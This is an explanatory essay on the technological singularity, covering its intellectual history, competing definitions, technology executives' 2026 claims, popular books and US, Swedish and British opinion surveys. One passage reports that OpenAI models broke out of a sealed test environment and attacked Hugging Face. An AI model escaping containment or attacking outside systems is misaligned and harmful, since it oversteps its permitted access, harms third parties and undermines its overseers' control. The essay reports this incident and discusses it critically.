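# The Technological Singularity: Popular Expectations and the Evidence for Them

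## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or follow. Writers differ on whether its defining feature is greater-than-human intelligence, the speed of change, or the failure of prediction. For decades the people who argued about it were mostly science-fiction writers, futurists and members of internet forums. The idea reached a wider audience in 2026, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and several other technology executives said that the singularity had already begun. Kahn collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026).

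The term "singularity" is borrowed from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists use the term for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to spread the technological sense, both meant it as a comparison. Vinge said in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that nothing need become infinite, and that the similarity is that the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Kurzweil also calls the term a metaphor in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

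### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam is summarizing the conversation and does not make clear who chose the word. He also does not mention thinking machines. Kurzweil later printed the line as von Neumann's own words, although Ulam's text does not establish that they were.

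The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition when they quote the passage.

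Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the method was better, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks.

Vinge applied the term "singularity" to superhuman machine intelligence, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for about thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

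Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would bring a glut of technical riches but no singularity. He compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would open an equally wide gap, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work, hardware progress would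 level off in the early 2000s and no computer or network would ever wake up.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a mass readership and shifted the emphasis to growth rates. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days on a lake. The lake's owner sees no problem when they cover less than one per cent of the water, but seven doublings later they cover all of it. He estimated that the rate of technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

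Two of Kurzweil's predicted dates are still widely known. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human, and he treats this as the arrival of human-level AI. He had already given that date in a 1999 book. He expects the singularity itself around 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024.

The reasoning behind 2045 is simple enough to check. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it as follows:

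- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
- The world by then spends at least $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year. Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about that figure.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second on its own. One year's new hardware then has a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

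Kurzweil calls that last stage the singularity. AI Impacts objects that the calculation doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, when the world's hardware would already match human capacity in the early 2030s. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that machines need the right software too, and he relies on a separate argument that brain science will supply it in time. The 2045 date therefore depends on both a hardware trend and a judgement about how much hardware is enough, so a reader who doubts the judgement can accept the trend and still reject the date.

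### Three ideas under one name

Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "the singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), including the moment when growth begins to slow down. He found that the main ones fall into three groups, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

One group of ideas about the singularity concerns accelerating change. Technology helps people make more technology, so each period brings more change than the one before, and the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. Vinge's idea is a prediction horizon: once minds smarter than any human shape events, people can no longer work out what those minds will do. Good's idea is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused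 by AI systems designing better AI systems.

Yudkowsky observed that the three views support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Suppose someone forecasts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors and faster chips, and smarter-than-human AI arrives well before then. The forecaster is now predicting the work of minds that, on the strong horizon view, nobody can predict. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will follow the same curve after those minds take over the research, but an intelligence explosion would make it depart from that curve. Kurzweil's answer to the horizon view is that people will enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up with the change.

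A chess program shows how each idea can be true without the others. We can rate the program's strength on a scale where the world champion scores 100.

If engineers raise its score from 10 by two points a year, it will match the champion after 45 years and then pull ahead. From then on, nobody can reliably foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. This prediction horizon arises without progress accelerating or any machine designing anything. Sandberg describes a general model of this kind, in which human ability stays flat and machine ability rises at a constant rate. He adds that people notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it, so even steady progress could look like a sudden jump.

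Now suppose the engineers double the score every ten years, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, and then their method can't raise it any further. Change has accelerated for thirty years along a predictable curve, but the champion still wins and people have done all the design work.

Or the score sits at 5 for decades until someone lets the program rewrite its own code. Each version makes a better one, the score reaches 80 within a week, and then it stalls. That is an intelligence explosion in miniature. No long history of acceleration led up to it, and the champion can still read the program's play. (Good's own version ends far above human level, where the horizon would probably come along with it.)

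The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats Good's mechanism as the core meaning of the word and distinguishes it from a strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite. The argument for the strict sense supposes that AI systems as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so after four years the number of doublings would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, and Sandberg found few writers, if any, who believe in infinite progress. The arithmetic still matters because speed and intelligence could increase a great deal before reaching physical limits. Chalmers also points out that faster thinking and better thinking are separate, and either could accelerate without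 the other.

Because "singularity" has so many meanings, some specialists now avoid the word. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that people who work on keeping AI under human control seldom use it and prefer narrower terms.

### The basic terms, and two questions that people run together

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasts vary with the test used. Chalmers defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Kurzweil uses a strict form of the Turing test. He notes that a machine able to pass it would have to hide much of its ability, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. By his measure, "human-level" AI would already be far better than people at most things.

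Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training means fitting a system to large amounts of data.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software should feed back fastest, because the main delay is training a new model. Chip production should be slowest, because it requires building factories. If recursive self-improvement ran fast enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion. But AI could also help with AI research for years and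 yield only modest gains from each round.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed refers to how long that transition takes. Knowing when AI will reach a given level does not settle how fast takeoff will be, or vice versa.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI sooner than Chalmers does, but a slower takeoff after it. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. In 2005, Vinge contrasted "soft" takeoffs lasting years with "hard" ones of perhaps under 100 hours, and listed Kurzweil's book among the soft ones. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Yet he thought it reasonable to suppose that the remaining steps to superintelligence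 would take only years. Even a real breakthrough can therefore bring a timeline forward without showing that anything sudden will follow.

Two expectations now dominate popular accounts of the singularity. The first is a sudden leap, in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it almost at once. Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". The second is a merger, in which people join their minds to AI through brain implants, nanotechnology or software copies of the brain. Kurzweil includes the merger in his definition of the singularity. Vinge listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and Good's argument does not involve such links.

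A leap in AI and a merger of humans with machines could each happen without the other. AI could leap ahead while human brains stay as they are, or brain implants could become common while AI improves at a steady pace. The leap depends on how quickly research can go once AI does most of it, while the merger depends on surgery, neuroscience and what people will agree to have put in their heads.

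## How business leaders and popular books present the singularity

During 2026, founders or chief executives of five technology companies told the public that the singularity had begun or was close. Their statements, and the popular books that gave them much of their vocabulary, are good evidence of who promises what, but they can't show how many people believe the promises. An executive's announcement that something has happened also isn't much evidence that it has. It helps to ask which meaning of "singularity" each speaker had in mind and what would prove the speaker wrong.

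### The declarations of 2026

On a podcast in early January, Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported that he also spoke of exponential growth in AI and a coming era of abundance. His description combines accelerating change with Vinge's prediction horizon. Musk named no quantity or threshold, so it is hard to think of a measurement that would refute his claim.

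Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk made a prediction that is easier to check. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI "smarter than any human" perhaps by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. Read strictly, the prediction will be wrong if people still think better than the best AI in some important way at the end of 2027. They still did in October 2026. On a test of understanding what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, people scored about 93% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 54%.

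Musk has missed such dates before. According to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. In February he described a new social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). A month earlier, he had said that we had already entered it.

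Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May with a line about "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include it. The line spread without the fuller explanation he gave at Stanford University that week. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis says that people will look back in about ten years and realise that this period was the foothills. By "singularity" he means the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in 2030, give or take a year.

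Hassabis's use of the term doesn't quite match any of the three standard meanings. Accelerating change comes closest, since he expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. His claim would be wrong if AGI did not arrive by the early 2030s, or if it arrived and society changed at an ordinary pace. He also places the singularity in the future, although headlines listed him among those who say it is here. In an interview with Axios, *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He also described progress so far as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive but the systems do not yet get better on their own.

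On a podcast on 25 July, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The technology analyst Brian Jackson, interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), did not think the incident supported Altman's claim. In his view, the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, OpenAI could still shut them down, and they had not shown that they could sustain themselves.

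Altman did not define the singularity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Altman's earlier essay on the subject didn't define it either. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, University of Sydney professors Riemer and Peter (2026) propose a strict definition and judge Altman by it. They require machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They point out that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and making a smarter one requires people to start a new training run.

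That argument is weaker than it looks, because Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that designs a better successor, not one that rewrites itself while running. The stronger part of the objection is that people still direct the process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Riemer and Peter also argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If they are right, nobody can say either that AI has overtaken people or that it has fallen short, which is a stronger objection to the word than to Altman's claim.

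On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In a June 2025 essay he had written that we were "past the event horizon". Over eighteen months he described the singularity as past, then under way, then still to come, and it is hard to name an observation that would have contradicted all three descriptions. He made his meaning clearer in the December interview, saying that it is hard to have intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, which is the horizon Vinge described. He wanted limits on AI so that people could still make good predictions.

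The founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, used "singularity" in the most modest sense. They and a colleague, Will Gaybrick, signed a letter to investors dated 19 August, which a Stripe spokesperson confirmed as authentic, according to the trade publication Payments Dive. In it, Stripe (2026) calls "singularity" a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term, then says "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They had seen a sharp upward turn in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start firms. They distinguished this from "millenarian forecasts", meaning predictions that the whole world is about to be transformed.

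Stripe's claim is about accelerating change, and it would be weaker if firm creation fell back to its old trend or if economists traced the rise to something other than AI. The word "decided" marks the claim as a working assumption, but Kahn later quoted the founders as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which makes it a statement of fact.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the longest argument. "The singularity is here," he told economists and officials in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He published the text in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026). His definition in a later issue, *Import AI 480*, is a version of accelerating change: the singularity is the period when scientific and technological progress outruns people's ability to make sense of it.

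Most of Clark's evidence concerns AI that does science. In one example, physicists wrote fifty unpublished problems to test AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from some of the official ones, the physicists found subtle errors in their own calculations, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The score is impressive, but it can't show that science as a whole is moving faster than people can follow, which Clark's definition also requires. His claim would look wrong if researchers kept up with AI's results.

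For generations, no individual has been able to keep up with all of science, so Clark's condition, read literally, was met long before modern AI. He needs a stricter version in which whole professions fall behind. Mathematics may be the first case. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

Clark quoted Vinge's line about a point where "our models must be discarded", but then used a model to forecast economic growth. Anthropic's simulations put US economic output at $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly. The forecast is useful because it gives a specific figure and date, but being able to make it means that the point Vinge described has not been reached. Vinge also expected greater-than-human minds to drive progress, whereas Clark pictures each human scientist supervising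 hundreds or thousands of AI scientists.

### Interests and warnings

All of these speakers had a commercial interest in AI. Musk's January remarks came as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek interpreted his later AI claims as an attempt to link Tesla, whose car sales were falling, to enthusiasm about AI. Stripe's letter announced its largest acquisition, a company that routes requests to AI models. It also presented private ownership as an advantage in unpredictable times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) inferred from this that any stock-market listing remained on hold. A Chinese profile of Clark, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), reports that Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September. Hassabis ended two hours of product announcements with his line.

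Marcus thinks that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. Hassabis also criticized his peers, telling the Stanford audience that some of them were "way too certain" and that the public may be detecting ulterior motives such as raising money.

Still, these people see unreleased models and know things that outsiders don't, so their interest doesn't prove them wrong. It is a reason to give weight to the evidence they offer and very little to the announcement.

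Several of these business leaders also warn of danger, so they are not acting simply as salesmen. Altman said in December that he was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong, and he called for limits on how fast and how far it goes. Clark told the IMF that AI companies could lose control of the technology if they let AI research run with too little oversight, and he asked for rules and restraint. Hassabis fears a "race to the bottom" on safety and would have preferred AGI to be built in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took ten years longer.

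Warning people about a product can also make it seem powerful, and some people dismissed the Hugging Face incident as a marketing stunt. But the kind of limits Altman wants would restrict his own company, so it would be odd to request them purely for publicity.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to automate much of AI research soon, but he prefers the term "the AI exponential" to "the singularity".

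### The gentle singularity

*The Gentle Singularity*, the essay in which Altman placed humanity past the event horizon, is the best-known account of a singularity that people barely notice. Altman wrote that AI had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He argued that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", so people who marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel. Even the merger of people with machines, he wrote, "happens slowly". He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, while people went on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

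Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break, when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. Yet Kurzweil and Altman largely agree about the shape of the curve. Altman describes "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks like that, and exponential curves are Kurzweil's main subject.

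If some measure of AI doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold over any ten years, whether they start in 2006, 2026 or 2046. If the singularity is only this growth, it could equally well begin in any year, and a speaker can announce it in any of them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly accepted a similar point from a reader. He replied that the older idea was a phase transition, a change of state like water turning to ice, and admitted that he had confused it with the intelligence explosion that might cause it. Kurzweil avoids the problem of dating the singularity by adding a threshold, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The threshold may be arbitrary, but anyone can check whether the hardware has reached it.

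Musk, Altman and Clark all use the image of a black hole's event horizon. According to general relativity, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. The image therefore makes it even easier to announce that we have crossed over, even if daily life looks much as it did last year.

A looser definition of the singularity is easier to meet. Riemer and Peter require greater-than-human intelligence and self-improvement without human direction, and 2026 does not meet that standard. If science only has to advance faster than humans can understand it, Clark has a reasonable case in mathematics. If a sharp turn in business statistics is enough, Stripe can give an exact date. But the weaker claim implies much less. A surge in new firms is no reason to expect superintelligence or the end of ageing, even though the word "singularity" brings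 both to mind. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a commentator, Szczerba, who sensibly separates the weaker claim from the stronger one. He allows that Altman may be right about a gentler singularity, in which AI steadily reshapes work and research, but he sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control or of a point of no return.

"Gentle" also describes how Altman thinks the change will feel, which is separate from its speed. His essay considers AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, and progress can be that fast and still be smooth.

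Commentators disagree about how reassuring Altman's essay should be. The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats it as serious but also meant to persuade, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for writing the essay but objects that it tries to convince readers everything will be fine, when he thinks that by default it won't be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and describes its thesis as AI being "all upside". That overstates the essay's optimism, because Altman mentions the lost jobs and warns that a small flaw in an AI system does great harm when hundreds of millions of people use it.

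### What popular works promise and threaten

When these executives took up the word, it was already associated with promises, many of them Kurzweil's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, lists them: no poverty, no disease, and machines that satisfy every human desire. People alive at the time would "live as long as we want" and, Kurzweil says, be funnier, sexier and better at music. His 2005 book describes the coming period as neither utopian nor dystopian, but a reader could easily miss that.

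Time magazine emphasized immortality when it put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover in 2011, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The article, by Lev Grossman, was more careful. Grossman admitted that the idea of superintelligent immortal cyborgs sets off an "intellectual gag reflex", but argued that it deserved sober evaluation as a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth.

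Tim Urban's two-part essay on his illustrated blog Wait But Why gives the threat as much weight as the promise (Urban, 2015). The second part, *The AI Revolution*, is subtitled "Our Immortality or Our Extinction". The essay is also among the clearest popular statements of the idea of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Urban first distinguishes the speed of intelligence from its quality. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not work out how to build an intricate model with specialised tools, because it lacks the necessary kinds of thought. Even when it sees a skyscraper, it cannot grasp that anyone built it.

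Urban then draws intelligence as a staircase on which humans stand a little above chimpanzees. A machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the chimpanzee, and we could not understand what it does even if it tried to explain. He writes that in an intelligence explosion, a machine might take years to climb one step near the chimpanzee's level, but only hours once it is two steps above humans. Once it is ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second.

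The staircase is memorable, and much of the argument's persuasive force comes from it. It rests on the assumptions that intelligence comes in comparable steps along a single scale, which Riemer and Peter deny, and that each step makes the next one easier for a machine to climb. Urban's hours and seconds are illustrations of what such an explosion would look like, not measurements, and he introduces them with "might".

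### The comparison with religion

Popular accounts of the singularity, like some religious prophecies, give an approaching date when the world will be transformed and people will escape death. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that scientists and engineers should work on the world's real problems instead.

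In his 2010 book Apocalyptic AI, the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that popular science books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that tradition, the present world is flawed and will soon end, and the faithful will enter a perfected world in new, purified bodies. In the books about AI, people leave their mortal bodies by moving their minds into machines, and evolution replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen.

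The comparison suits Kurzweil's promises and Urban's choice between immortality and extinction, but it hardly applies to Good, whose argument promises no salvation. Stripe's founders explicitly rejected millenarian forecasts in their letter, yet the commentary *The silicon god delusion* accuses them of stating vague ideas with "axiomatic certainty". The charge is only partly fair, since they also concede in the letter that nobody can know in detail how AI will reshape the world.

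Kurzweil answers critics such as Horgan by saying that his predictions rest on data about the exponential growth of computing. The data may or may not support his conclusions, but he is right that evidence should settle the dispute, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. For example, an astronomer's prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth may sound like a religious prophecy, but we would test it by checking the asteroid's orbit.

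People who badly want to escape death, or who enjoy having seen the future before everyone else, may accept weak arguments for the singularity, so their conviction is poor evidence for it. But believers sometimes question their own hopes. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that would benefit the world, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to bring it about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making it safe.

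## What opinion surveys find the public expects

Most people surveyed do not expect the sudden leap in machine intelligence that popular accounts of the singularity describe. Most expect AI to take jobs, and majorities of Americans call the end of disease and ageing a good reason to build it. Pollsters almost never ask about the singularity by name, so nearly all the evidence comes from questions about its parts, such as whether AI will outperform people and when. The answers depend heavily on the wording, and some respondents contradict themselves within a single poll.

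### AI now and in ten years

From 31 March to 2 April 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to rate how capable AI is now at 22 kinds of work, "compared to people who do these things professionally", and then how capable it will be in a decade. For scientific research, 26% said AI is already better than professionals, and 28% said it will be in ten years. For translation, the share fell from 47% to 45%. The largest increases were for medical diagnosis, from 22% to 31%, and for driving, from 14% to 22%. Across all 22 tasks, the average increase was four percentage points.

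Each respondent saw only 15 of the tasks, so about 750 people rated each task, and a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. But if the public expected a leap, the two sets of answers would be much further apart. Anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years should choose the top option, "much better than people", for nearly every task. Only 9% chose it for scientific research, while a third thought AI would still be worse than professional scientists and 20% weren't sure.

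YouGov (2025) had asked 1,122 US adult citizens the same questions in August 2025, and those respondents expected more progress. The table shows the percentage who rated AI as better than professionals at each of the ten tasks for which both polls asked about the present and the future.

| Task | Aug 2025: now | Aug 2025: in a decade | Spring 2026: now | Spring 2026: in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
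| Translating languages | 42 | 57 | 47 | 45 |
| Creating software | 29 | 44 | 34 | 37 |
| Scientific research | 24 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20 | 32 | 22 | 31 |
| Creating visual art | 20 | 28 | 22 | 24 |
| Writing news articles | 17 | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Customer service | 15 | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Driving cars | 16 | 23 | 14 | 22 |
| Writing TV scripts | 14 | 19 | 14 | 19 |
| Conducting therapy | 11 | 16 | 10 | 14 |

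The average expected gain on these tasks fell from about ten points in 2025 to about four in 2026. People may have become less hopeful about AI's future, but the order of the questions could have caused the change. YouGov asked about the future first in 2025 and about the present first in 2026. Someone who has just rated AI's ability today may repeat that rating for ten years' time. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have to give each order to a random half of the same sample. Even in 2025, respondents' expectations fell well short of a leap in ability, since only about a third expected AI to be better than scientists by 2035.

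Americans were split over whether AI already thinks better than the average person. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens on 16–20 July 2026, 33% said it does, 29% said it thinks worse and 25% said about the same. They rated AI higher on factual questions (44% better, 18% worse) than on questions that need creativity (25% better, 37% worse).

Some answers in that poll were more about politicians than about AI. For example, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely to say it about Trump, and Republicans about Biden. Answers about AI's future may likewise express what people think of AI rather than what they expect to happen.

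Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a yearly survey with Bentley University, also found that few people see AI as superior to humans. More Americans than in 2023 say that AI is about as good as people at driving, or at giving financial or medical advice, but the share who say it is better has hardly changed.

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup put the share at 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70% in March, up from 56% eleven months earlier, and YouGov's spring poll found 64%. The polls worded the question differently, and 18% of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure. These answers are not evidence that people believe in superintelligence, because an employer can replace a worker with AI that is cheaper but no better at the job.

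### From human-level to superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest of any survey to asking about an intelligence explosion. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI.

Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental work. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from one to the other could be rapid, "potentially within months or even weeks". Few respondents believed that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, according to Bryson Gillette's summary. This result is more convincing because the material they had read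 favoured the opposite answer.

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Together, these figures imply a gap of roughly three years. That is slower than "months or even weeks", but much faster than the sixteen years Kurzweil puts between human-level AI and the singularity.

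An earlier poll found a longer gap between when people expected human-level AI and when they expected much smarter AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of US adults for the research firm Public First. Of those surveyed, 55% expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, and 28% thought one already existed. About half expected an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human by the 2040s, but not sooner. More than 40% said an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, which means many respondents had in mind something other than the usual definitions of AGI.

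#### What a description does to the answers

The Future of Life Institute's survey and YouGov's spring poll are hard to reconcile. In the Institute's survey, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, which the Institute described as AI that would make scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers. In YouGov's poll, 28% expected AI to be better than professional scientists at research within ten years. Anyone who expects the first should also expect the second, so YouGov's figure should be at least as high as the Institute's.

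The description probably explains part of the difference. Pollsters often have to describe a technology such as superhuman AI before asking about it, because some respondents have never heard of it. But a description can also influence their answers. The Institute told respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, which makes it sound like a product on its way. YouGov only named a task and asked for a rating. The samples also differed, so measuring the description's effect would require an experiment that showed it to a random half of respondents.

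Only about half of the Institute's respondents said they had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. Many of the others probably formed their opinions on the spot from a short description, and a slightly different one might have led them to different opinions.

Such views can be unsettled. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 US adults on 23–27 October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", yet 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. Both could be true if an AI escaped human control without being more intelligent than people, but few respondents can have had that in mind. The question offered no "not sure" option, and people without a firm view tend to agree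 with whatever statement they are shown.

#### Evidence from Sweden and Britain

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer a survey about whether and when they expected certain developments. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 of them completed it. YouGov instead selects respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, then weights their answers to match the population. People who join panels may be unusual, and random invitations avoid that problem. However, three quarters of the Swedes invited did not complete the survey, and they may have been less interested in AI than those who did.

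Of the Swedes surveyed, 83% thought AI would bring major medical breakthroughs, most often in six to ten years. Only 28% thought computers or robots would ever do all types of jobs as well as people, and 13% expected this within ten years. Most (66%) said AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Among those who did expect such machines, the most common answer was that they were more than twenty years away.

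Both questions about advanced AI probably made respondents look more sceptical than they were. "All types of jobs" is a very demanding condition, and even AI researchers give much later dates when a survey asks about occupations instead of tasks. The superintelligence question combined superintelligence with loss of control, so a person who expected it to stay under control had to answer no. The survey also came before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and a repeat might find earlier dates.

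Few surveys have asked the same question long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out. One exception is YouGov's tracker *Robot intelligence*. Twice a year, YouGov asks roughly a thousand US adults which of several statements they agree with most. The options include that robots will surpass human intelligence in the future and that most robots already have.

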